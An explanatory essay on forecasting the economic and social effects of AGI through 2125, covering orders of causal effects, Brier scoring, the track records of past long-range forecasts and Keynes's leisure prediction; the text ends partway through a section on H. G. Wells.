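# Forecasting AGI from 2025 to 2125: second- and third-order effects and the use of scenarios

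## What first-, second- and third-order effects are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Most published forecasts about AGI concern when it will exist. Forecasting its effects on the world as far ahead as 2125 is a different task because it requires following chains of cause and effect, in which people use a technology, others respond to that use, and the responses have further effects. Analysts call the successive links in such a chain first-, second- and third-order effects.

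### What AGI means, and what a forecast of it dates

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, use nearly the same definition of AGI. They concede that it leaves open which tasks count and how many of them make up "most". Surveys of AI researchers instead use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older version required only that a machine carry out most professions as well as a typical person. In October 2025, a group of researchers proposed testing AI against the abilities of a well-educated adult, such as reasoning and memory. Their method yields a score instead of a threshold. GPT-4 (2023) got 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) got 57 percent.

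Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some modellers quantify this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The term suits a forecaster who cares only about consequences, but it is a poor starting point for tracing them because its definition already includes a large effect on society.

Forecasts and policy recommendations vary with the definition of AGI. In a 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median dates for high-level machine intelligence and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. Participants in 2024 war games recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

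Even people who agree on a definition of AGI may be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: capability, deployment and societal transformation. A capability first exists in some system, probably inside the company that built it, and outsiders may find this hard to verify. Deployment comes when firms and individuals build the capability into widely used products or daily work. Societal transformation begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 could therefore both be right.

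The length of the gaps between these stages is disputed. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than motors and wiring. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also speed up its own deployment. But user counts measure only deployment, while the electrification lag was between adoption and measurable gains, so ChatGPT's growth is not enough to predict how long that later step will take for AI.

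### Effects of effects

A first-order effect follows directly from using a technology. A second-order effect follows when people, firms and governments respond to a first-order effect, and a third-order effect follows from those responses. "Higher-order" covers everything from the second order onwards. The order is the number of causal steps from the use of the technology to the effect.

The best-known illustration concerns television. Porter, in *Technology Assessment*, an article of 1995, adapts it from work that the technology analyst Joseph Coates published in 1971. It has six steps:

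1. People have a new source of entertainment and information at home.
2. They stay in more, instead of going out to the clubs and bars where they used to meet.
3. Residents of a community meet less often and know each other less well.
4. As strangers, they find it hard to unite over common problems, and individuals feel more and more cut off from their neighbours.
5. Members of a family come to depend on each other for most of their psychological needs.
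6. Husbands and wives cannot meet such heavy demands, grow frustrated, and may divorce.

Each step is plausible given the one before it, and probably few people who bought a television expected the last one. But the chain is not evidence that television caused divorces, because it contains no measurements and leaves out everything else that was changing in family life. Porter calls Coates's analyses "semi-serious" and mentions that Coates's companion pieces on the car and the refrigerator also end with divorce as a sixth-order effect. Since the chains for three such different machines all end the same way, the ending probably owes a good deal to Coates's own choices. Porter claims only that the chains convey the idea that effects have further effects, and that studying these can reduce uncertainty about the future but cannot remove it.

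### Where the idea came from

The idea took shape in the United States in the 1960s, partly through the space programme. The 1958 law that created NASA required the agency to commission long-range studies of the effects of its work. In 1962 NASA gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences a grant to research the intended and unintended consequences of space exploration for American life. According to the Academy's *Space Exploration and Society*, the project looked for ways to anticipate, detect and measure these secondary effects. One volume compared the space programme with the railways. Another, *Social Indicators* (1966), proposed statistics on how well a society is doing, to complement economic statistics. The third, *Second-Order Consequences* (1969), by Raymond Bauer with Richard Rosenbloom and Laure Sharp, gave the subject its name.

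Bauer's book was mainly about method. In an early Finnish review, *Kirjallisuuden tarkastelua*, Heiskanen praised its clarity about research technique but judged its findings on actual effects scattered and uninformative. Heiskanen wanted the researchers to trace effects systematically, from the field of the invention directly to neighbouring fields and from those indirectly to others, which is close to counting by causal distance.

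Congress meanwhile wanted warning of technology's side effects, from pesticides to unsafe cars. Emilio Daddario, who chaired a House subcommittee on science, proposed a board for "technology assessment" in 1967, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress created the office in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. Coates, who led a National Science Foundation programme on technology assessment, supplied its lasting definition. The International Association for Impact Assessment's guide *Technology Assessment* reports it as the study of a technology's effects on society, with emphasis on those that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed".

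Those three adjectives describe different properties, and writers have used each of them to sort effects. Black (1971), in *Technology Assessment*, sorted them by intention. The first-order effect is the goal an organisation pursues, and second-order effects are the by-products it was not looking for. A 1972 definition from George Washington University, quoted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment in Business and Government* (1977), also equates secondary and higher-order impacts with unplanned ones. Sadeh, in *Societal Impacts of the Apollo Program*, still uses "second-order" to mean unintended.

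Others classified effects by when they appear. Clarence Danhof's paper in *Technology Assessment*, a volume of seminar proceedings (Kasper, 1969), treats Eve as the first technology assessor. The immediate result of eating the fruit was a good taste, the intermediate result was an awareness of nakedness and the invention of clothes, and the long-range result was the loss of Eden. Danhof added that when consequences take a very long time to emerge, analysts can connect them to their cause only with complex techniques, if at all.

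Classifying effects by intention, delay or causal distance often gives the same result, which is why the vocabulary is so loose, but the results can differ. Sadeh credits the Apollo 8 astronauts' 1968 photographs of the Earth with helping to start the modern environmental movement. If nobody planned the photographs to have that influence, all of it is second-order by intention. By causal distance, the pictures are a first-order effect of flying to the Moon, and the public's response to them is a second-order effect.

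Causal distance is more useful for forecasting than intention or delay. Whether an effect is intended depends on whose aims are considered, and over a century there will be many parties with different aims. Delay is a poor guide to how an effect comes about, because one link in a causal chain may take a week and the next forty years. A third-order effect in one industry can therefore arrive before a first-order effect in another.

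The order of an effect does not indicate its size. Black observed that consequences nobody was looking for have sometimes mattered as much as those people sought. But in physics and economics "second-order" often suggests a correction small enough to ignore, and Black complained that model-builders set such effects aside by habit.

### The office-work example

Suppose that AI comes to do most of the work that people now do at a computer and could do from anywhere. That is a first-order effect of using AGI. Employers respond by hiring fewer people. Money that used to go to salaries goes to the owners of firms and to the suppliers of AI, and employees' share of national income falls. These are second-order effects. Governments that relied on taxing wages then collect less from them and change how they raise money, perhaps by taxing profits, consumption or the use of AI. The new tax system is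 a third-order effect.

No step in this example is certain. Cheaper office work might lead firms to expand and hire people for tasks that AI does badly. Employees' share of income might then not fall, and the tax problem might never arise. A third-order effect can also alter the first-order effect that led to it. For example, a heavy tax on the use of AI would slow its adoption.

An effect's order also depends on where one starts counting. The tax reform is a first-order effect for a finance ministry that starts from the fall in employees' share of income, but a fourth-order effect for an engineer who starts from the falling price of computing.

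| Event | Counting from the use of AGI | Counting from cheaper computing | Counting from the fall in employees' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build AGI | Before the count | First | Before the count |
| AI does most remote office work | First | Second | Before the count |
| Employers hire less; employees' share of income falls | Second | Third | Starting point |
| Governments change how they raise money | Third | Fourth | First |

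An effect's order also depends on how finely the analyst divides the chain. An analyst who treats the drop in hiring and the fall in employees' share as separate links will call the tax reform a fourth-order effect even when counting from the use of AGI. The television example has the same ambiguity: the account in IAIA's guide begins with people going less to local clubs, so divorce is the fifth change on its list rather than the sixth. An order number is therefore meaningful only with a stated starting point and a written-out chain. Two forecasters who disagree over whether an effect is second- or third-order may still expect exactly the same events.

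### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date. An example, with invented figures, is "There is a 40 percent chance that AI will do most remote office work in the United States by the end of 2040." The forecaster also has to say how to measure "most" and which jobs count as remote office work, so that people can check the forecast later.

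A conditional forecast is a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another happens: "If AI does most remote office work by the end of 2040, there is a 60 percent chance that employees' share of national income will be at least five percentage points lower in 2050 than in 2025." These figures are also invented. If the condition is not met, the forecast is void and counts as neither right nor wrong. Second- and third-order effects suit this form because each depends on an earlier effect.

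Conditional forecasts are also more useful to people who have to act. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a probability of 20 percent about whether a given policy would change it, and they recommend asking how the forecast shifts under different choices. In 1971, Black similarly asked assessors for a separate distribution of possible outcomes under each policy a government might adopt. Conditional forecasts need care because two things can occur together without one causing the other. For example, if governments that expect job losses are the ones that tax AI, job losses may be higher where the tax exists even though the tax did not cause them.

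A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way events could go, not necessarily the likeliest. A scenario for the office-work example might describe a country that loses half its revenue from wage taxes in the 2040s and tries taxing computing, but turns to a land tax after firms move their data centres abroad. Readers often mistake a scenario for a forecast because it is detailed, but its author need not believe it will happen. The method has its roots among military planners, who prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts in the same way.

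### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Suppose that in each past decade, three countries in ten made a major change to their tax system. Someone with no other information about a country could reasonably give it a 30 percent chance of doing so in the coming decade. It is hard to decide which past events are of the same kind as AGI, since nothing quite like it has happened before.

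Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30 percent of the events she gave a 30 percent chance happen, and the same holds for her other probabilities. Because calibration describes a set of forecasts, a single outcome can rarely show whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all *N* forecasts:

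Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose that three of the ten countries change their taxes. Anna gave every country a 30 percent chance. Her squared gap is 0.7² = 0.49 for each of the three that changed and 0.3² = 0.09 for each of the seven that did not, so her score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Ben studied each country's finances, then gave five of them 60 percent and the other five 0 percent. All three countries that changed were among the five he gave 60 percent, so his score is (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) / 10 = 0.12.

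Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated in this invented case. Anna's events happened 30 percent of the time. The events Ben rated at 60 percent happened 60 percent of the time, and none of the events he ruled out happened. Ben has the better score because he could tell the more likely countries from the others. Anna knew only the base rate, but she still scored better than someone answering 50 percent every time.

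Forecasts can be scored only after their outcomes are known. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from many people, has a good calibration record on questions that have closed, but Sarma and colleagues caution that skill on short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. They also note that AI experts have no track record of predicting the arrival of AGI. A forecast about tax systems in 2125 will have no Brier score until that year, so until then readers can judge it only by its reasoning and by how similar forecasts have fared.

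## How accurate past long-range forecasts have been

Forecasts for 2125 cannot be checked yet, but a few researchers have compared older predictions, including some for 2000 and 2020, with what happened. The success rates they found range from below 10 percent to above 70 percent, partly because they counted different things as a success. In the most informative test, which was also one of the smallest, specialists and generalists gave probabilities for events up to 25 years away.

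### What the graders found

In *The Year 2000* (1967), one of the most famous works of professional futurism, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Richard Albright had a panel grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the panel's eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and a forecast passed if its average rating was "good" or better. About 45 of the 100 passed. The panel gave high marks to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 percent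 of the forecasts in computing and communication passed, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields.

Forecasters of military technology seem to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluates 81 forecasts about ground warfare, nearly all for 2020, taken from works by five writers dating from 1991 to 2000. These works include a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army graded the forecasts and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

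Two larger studies from a US consultancy produced lower figures. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 300 forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 percent of those looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of the longer ones did. Carie Mullins, a member of the 2013 team, then ran a follow-up for Open Philanthropy on forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to energy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including UN reports, NASA studies and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*. Mullins could establish the outcomes of 435 forecasts, of which 152 (35 percent) succeeded.

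Success varied by subject. Fye and colleagues, like Albright, found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most, though nothing in their data explained why. In Mullins's sample, the success rate was highest for population forecasts (41 percent) and lowest for economic ones (18 percent, or 17 of 91). The economic figure is probably more relevant to forecasts of what AGI will do than the finding about computers, because although AGI is a computing technology, its effects on growth, jobs and wages are economic.

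Success also varied with the forecasting method, but this is harder to interpret. In Mullins's sample, forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48 percent of the time and forecasts from expert opinion 16 percent. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so the gap may reflect that study's faults more than those of experts in general. Similarly, more than half of the economic forecasts came from gaming and scenario exercises, which had a below-average success rate across the whole sample, so the method may partly explain why the economic forecasts did badly.

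### Why the success rates are hard to compare

Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, spent several years looking for lessons in studies like these. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them, partly because of vague wording in the forecasts. In 1964, RAND's forecasters expected automation to advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might include a chess computer or a machine that can only pass IQ tests. They also expected a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, anyone can check a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000.

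Graders usually leave out vague forecasts. Kott and Perconti dropped statements such as "growing role of information", and Mullins could not verify 43 percent of the forecasts that had seemed clear enough to assess. A success rate therefore covers only the forecasts that graders could check, which may be better or worse than the rest.

Most old forecasts also came without stated confidence levels, so nobody can check their calibration. Kahn and Wiener, a partial exception, wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation on their list, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to happen. Kahn and Wiener also published a list of 25 "less likely" innovations, some of which they would have backed at odds of five to one, or a probability of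 83 percent, so they must have thought the main list even more likely.

On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They were right about 45 percent of the time, while untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of their answers to hard general-knowledge questions are right 70 to 80 percent of the time. If Kahn and Wiener had put 90 percent on every item, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by putting 50 percent on every item. This reading is uncertain because they also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

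Muehlhauser also complains that few studies compare forecasts with a simple baseline, such as continuing the existing trend or polling educated people at the time. Without one, a forecaster can get a high success rate by predicting only what everyone expects. Kott and Perconti cite a test in which researchers in 1981 picked nine developments in mental health care that they expected to happen by 2011 and nine that they did not. They got 13 of the 18 right, or 72 percent. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, but nobody measured how well an ordinary nurse or doctor would have done.

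Mullins calculated that random guessing would succeed 21 percent of the time. Trend analysis, computer models and scenario exercises clearly exceeded that rate, but expert opinion succeeded only 17 percent of the time after Mullins removed outliers. Mullins nevertheless concluded that all the forecasting methods beat guessing. The test Mullins used could detect only whether a method was worse than guessing, and failing to detect that is no evidence that the method was better. Muehlhauser is also not convinced by Mullins's model of a random guesser.

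Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. In most of the exercises that Muehlhauser examined, nobody had made a concrete plan to check the forecasts. As far as he could tell, neither the forecasters nor the funders ever went back to check them, even for the best-known exercises. People may try harder when they expect to be scored, so the old record could understate what careful forecasters can do. It could also overstate their ability if the forecasts that are easiest to check are also the easiest to make.

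### How the grading rule moves the score

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast's timing as correct if the predicted year was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's length, and Mullins used the same rule. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 met this test if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, while a 1970 forecast of the same event had a window from 1991 to 2009.

This scoring rule affects estimates of how fast accuracy falls with time. Mullins found almost the same success rate at ten years (34 percent), at 11 to 20 years (33 percent) and beyond 20 years (36 percent), and concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. But the rule allowed wider targets for longer-range forecasts, so errors measured in years could have grown steadily while the success rate stayed the same. Fye and colleagues used the same rule and found a steep fall in accuracy after excluding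 forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so the two studies do not settle the question.

Kott and Perconti used an easier test. They counted a military technology as fully predicted if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had built and tested a working system, put it on sale or used it experimentally. No army had to adopt it, and a forecast was not marked down if the technology arrived fifteen years early. They argued that armies often wait for a war before they buy, and that a technology forecaster should not have to predict wars. Their rule was stricter in one respect, because they rewrote hedged statements ("possible, if research succeeds") as flat predictions. Even so, much of the gap between their 76 percent and the 14 percent of Fye and colleagues is probably there because it is easier to predict whether something will exist than when.

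Other evidence also suggests that it is harder to predict when an event will happen than whether it will. Fye and colleagues found that events predicted by experts were the most likely to have happened at some point, while quantitative methods were best at predicting dates. In Mullins's sample, when predicted events did occur, experts had missed the date by ten years on average, compared with about five for models and quantitative trends. The online essay *Futurism's Track Record*, which is not a systematic survey, similarly suggests that futurists have judged technical feasibility better than timing or social consequences. The Fye and Mullins studies both found that events came early about as often as late, so forecasters can't correct for the timing errors by adding or subtracting a few years.

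The treatment of near misses can also change a score. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky used predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, science-fiction writers he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. The research group Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and graded the predictions it found. Karnofsky counted those made for at least 30 years ahead, leaving out any that Arb had marked as ambiguous or as near misses. The table shows his counts, with the score recalculated under two other rules.

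| Writer | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Score without the ambiguous ones | Score if they count as wrong | Score if they count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% | 52% |

How one counts ambiguous cases affects the score more in small samples. Asimov's predictions about purely technical capabilities score 73 percent if one leaves out the ambiguous cases and 48 percent if one counts them as wrong.

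Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He accepts that past futurists were often overconfident, but rejects a criticism that people tend to confuse with this one, that futurists couldn't make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. Often, 40 to 50 percent of such predictions came true. He had a stake in this conclusion because he was arguing at the time that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics had replied that nobody can predict that far ahead.

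The software engineer Dan Luu disagrees and considers the record of futurists quite bad overall, according to Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*. Luu graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and none of those who had made enough checkable predictions scored above 10 percent. He objects that a near miss is still a miss, and that Arb marked some unfalsifiable statements as correct, such as that something "may well" happen. An article claimed that 86 percent of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions had come true and linked to a list of them on Wikipedia, but under Luu's stricter grading that list scored 7 percent.

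Luu has the better argument on near misses, since leaving them out removes failures from the count and makes the forecasts look more accurate. But this doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Counting every near miss as wrong lowers the three writers' combined score only to 37 percent, and Luu accepts that they did much better than the futurists on his list. The two men were mostly grading different people. The phrase "the track record of futurists" obscures differences like the one between Clarke, who often predicted that progress would be unexciting, and Kurzweil, who expected exponential growth in almost everything.

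### Probabilities for events up to 25 years away

To avoid most of these problems, a researcher has to ask precise questions in advance, collect probabilities and wait. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this on a small scale in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a larger project on expert political judgement. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last 25-year questions came due in 2022.

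In both years Tetlock asked how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked 40 questions about whether a country would lose territory to secessionists or change its borders with a neighbour. He chose topics where change is slow and uncommon to give the forecasters a fair chance of being right. Some forecasters were specialists in nuclear weapons or border conflicts, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

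Tetlock and colleagues compared both groups with two mechanical forecasting rules, one that always predicts no change and one that gives every country the base rate for the period. The second rule has an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that base rate in 1988 or 1997. The table shows the Brier scores.

| Question | Always "no change" | Base rate, known in hindsight | Generalists | Specialists |
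|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average error was 0.034 and the generalists' was 0.057. The specialists were better at distinguishing countries that went nuclear within 25 years from those that didn't. They gave the first group an average chance of 72 percent and the second 9 percent, while the generalists gave 52 and 13 percent. On borders, specialist knowledge made no detectable difference, with an average error of 0.097 for the specialists and 0.092 for the generalists. Error grew about 2.5 times as fast with each extra year on borders as on nuclear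 weapons.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has no comparably firm account of why borders move. If they are right, the value of expertise in long-range forecasting depends on how well experts in a field understand the causes of what they forecast, and a forecaster's standing as an expert is a poor substitute for that understanding. But they did not test this explanation, and two topics are too few to establish it.

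The evidence is thin in other ways. The study had 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, of whom 11 specialised in nuclear weapons and nine in borders. They spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything below 5 percent down to zero, so a risk of 4 percent and a risk of 0.1 percent got the same answer. Zeros made up 65 percent of all answers.

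The specialists' success also depends on very few events. The main comparison treats each combination of country, starting year and horizon as a separate question, which gives 126 questions about nuclear status. The answer was yes for only ten, all about India, Pakistan or North Korea, and Pakistan's 1998 tests alone settled five of those. The specialists still led when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the answers as though Iran had also acquired the bomb, so their lead does not depend on how that close case turned out.

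In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The 100-year question will not resolve until 2097 unless such an attack happens first. The nuclear specialists gave a lower probability than the generalists for the first 25 years (11 percent against 18), and since no such attack occurred, they have the better score so far. For the full century the two groups gave nearly the same answer, 40 and 42 percent, so the 25-year results don't help in choosing between their 100-year forecasts.

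The same question shows that forecasters who dismiss a rare catastrophe look skilled until it happens. Tetlock and colleagues calculated what the scores would have been if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists, who had thought war less likely, would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73, where lower is better. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions because it penalises forecasters far more heavily than the Brier score does for giving a tiny probability to an event that then occurs.

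They also fitted a curve to project how the errors would grow beyond 25 years. Shortly after year 50, the projected forecasts about borders score no better than always answering 50 percent. The projected forecasts about nuclear weapons score better than that for a century. Neither result offers much support for a forecast to 2125. The curve rests on three forecast horizons, and always answering 50 percent is a very poor strategy for events that seldom happen, so beating it would not show much skill.

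### Where a forecaster can start

In the studies by Albright and Mullins, predictions that a particular technology would exist by a particular year, one to three decades away, came true roughly 35 to 45 percent of the time. That range is a reasonable first guess for the probability of a new prediction of this kind. The guess should be higher if a single working example anywhere in the world would make the prediction correct, as in Kott and Perconti's study, and lower if the prediction is about the economy. The studies covered predictions that someone thought worth publishing, so these rates do not apply to claims that are almost certain or plainly absurd.

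This starting point mainly protects against overconfidence. Someone who gave each of Kahn and Wiener's innovations a 45 percent chance would have scored about 0.25, far better than 0.45 but no better than someone who gave each a 50 percent chance. To do better, a forecaster has to distinguish more likely claims from less likely ones, as the nuclear specialists did.

For conditions that change slowly, such as borders or the number of nuclear powers, the base rate of change is a better place to begin, and the forecaster then has to let the risk accumulate. If an event has the same chance *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is

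1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If the underlying risk of an event stays constant, a risk of 1 percent a year compounds to 63 percent over a century, and a risk of 10 percent every five years compounds to 41 percent over 25 years and 88 percent over 100. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who put the 5-year risk at 10 percent or more raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this calculation implies. However, constant risk is a strong assumption for a century that may include AGI.

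Averaging several people's forecasts also helps. In Tetlock's data, the average was more accurate than the typical individual on both topics and at every horizon, and the gain was largest at 25 years. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't correct a mistaken assumption that everyone shares.

None of these studies scores stated probabilities for forecasts more than 25 years ahead, and most of the success rates are for forecasts of 36 years or less. A forecaster estimating AGI's effects in the 2030s and 2040s can start with the figures above and adjust them. There is no comparable set of scored forecasts that look as far ahead as the 2090s, and a forecaster needs a causal argument to justify any probability for that decade that is far from the base rate.

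## How well past forecasters foresaw social consequences

Forecasts of AGI's effects mostly concern what people, firms and governments do once they have a technology, whereas graded lists of inventions mostly record whether a device existed by a certain date. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions about both technologies and their effects with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so, and those about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help.

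Wise's comparison does not explain why effects are harder to predict, but the forecasts themselves give a better idea, especially when the forecasters wrote down their reasoning.

### Keynes on growth and leisure

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published at the start of the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be "between four and eight times as high as it is to-day". He reasoned from compound growth. He calculated that capital growing by 2 percent a year would increase seven and a half times in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 percent a year. His range implies annual growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

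That forecast came true early. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, output per head after inflation had by 2008 reached 4.4 times its 1930 level in Britain and 5 times in the United States. For Britain, Keynes also did better than he would have by extending the past trend. British output per head had grown by about 0.9 percent a year between 1870 and 1929, and another century at that rate would have multiplied it only two and a half times. At the American rate of about 1.8 percent, output per head would have multiplied almost six times, so extending that trend would have worked as well as Keynes's forecast.

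Keynes's forecast about working time is his famous failure. He thought that people who no longer had to struggle for a living would still want some work and would share out what remained, and that "a fifteen-hour week may put off the problem for a great while". Fifteen hours a week is 780 hours a year. In 1929 the average worker in Britain, Germany or the United States worked roughly 2,300 hours, on Maddison's estimates. By 2023, according to the OECD, the figure was about 1,800 in the United States, 1,500 in Britain and 1,340 in Germany, counting part-time workers and allowing for holidays. Keynes's figure required a fall of two-thirds, but hours fell by about 40 percent in Germany, a third in Britain and less than a quarter in the United States.

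Later accounts often make Keynes's forecast bolder than it was. In Project Syndicate, *Labor's Paradise Lost* describes fifteen hours a week as all the work people would have to do to produce what they needed, and *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* says Keynes predicted that technology would "obviate the need for work". In Keynes's essay, the fifteen hours were meant to satisfy a psychological need for work, which he thought would last "for many ages to come".

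Keynes also attached conditions to his forecast. He wrote that the economic problem might be solved or "within sight of solution" within a century, "assuming no important wars and no important increase in population". The Second World War began within a decade, and the world's population has quadrupled since he wrote, so strictly speaking the forecast is void. The failed conditions don't explain his error about leisure, though. He expected war and population growth to slow the arrival of abundance, but it arrived on schedule in the countries he was writing about, and people there used the income differently than he had expected.

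Keynes also expected the moral code to change once accumulating wealth mattered less, until people saw the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". This is a third-order effect, because technology and capital first raise output, people respond by working less, and their values then change. He warned that avarice would have to remain useful for "at least another hundred years", so nobody can call this prediction wrong before 2030. However, it depends on people working less, and that step has already failed.

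### Why people did not take the leisure

One explanation is inequality. According to *Labor's Paradise Lost*, hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off have since taken most of the gains from rising productivity, which Keynes did not foresee. That may explain why low-paid workers could not afford to cut their hours, but not why the people who gained most kept working. In the United States, the well-paid now tend to work longer hours than the badly paid. Inequality also doesn't explain the period before 1980, when incomes in rich countries rose quickly and widely but hours were falling far too slowly to reach the fifteen a week Keynes predicted.

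Another explanation is that people wanted more than Keynes supposed. With output per head at 4.4 times its 1930 level, Britons could on average have had a 1930 standard of living for about a quarter of the work, but few chose to. Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only because satisfying such needs makes them "feel superior to" others. He admitted that relative needs might be insatiable, but based his conclusion on the absolute ones. He also treated absolute needs as fairly fixed, although people came to want things that hardly anyone could buy in 1930, such as antibiotics, air travel and central heating.

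Gary Becker and Luis Rayo offer a third explanation in Pecchi and Piga's collection *Revisiting Keynes*. Higher wages make people richer, which encourages them to work less, but they also raise the income people give up with every hour off, which encourages them to work more. Keynes based his picture of leisure on the wealthy of his own day, people with "an independent income but no associations or duties or ties", who lost no income by taking time off. Future workers would get richer through higher wages, so they would face both effects.

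Institutions also affect working hours. Germans and Americans have access to much the same technology, yet the average American works about 460 more hours a year, equivalent to over eleven forty-hour weeks. Differences in holiday law, union bargaining, taxes and part-time work probably account for much of the gap. Keynes wrote that "we shall endeavour" to share work widely, but he didn't say who would organise this or what would make employers agree.

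People also took some leisure that weekly hours don't measure, since they now spend more years in education and retirement than they did in 1930. These explanations are compatible, and the gap between Germany and the United States suggests that no law of economics fixed the outcome. Keynes could forecast growth by extending a trend, but to forecast hours he had to predict how people would divide their gains between goods and time under institutions that did not yet exist. His only evidence was the behaviour of the rich, which he found "very depressing" but set aside, confident that ordinary people would use their free time better.

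### Wells on transport and suburbs

H. G. Wells, already famous for his science fiction, published *Anticipations* in 1901, when few people had ridden in a car. He began with transport because he thought it determined where people could live. He expected workers to keep living within a tolerable daily journey of their jobs, so faster travel would let cities spread. By 2000, he thought, Londoners might have a choice of "nearly all England and Wales south of Nottingham and east of Exeter" as their suburb. He also expected motor vehicles to have their own wide roads, with opposing traffic separated.

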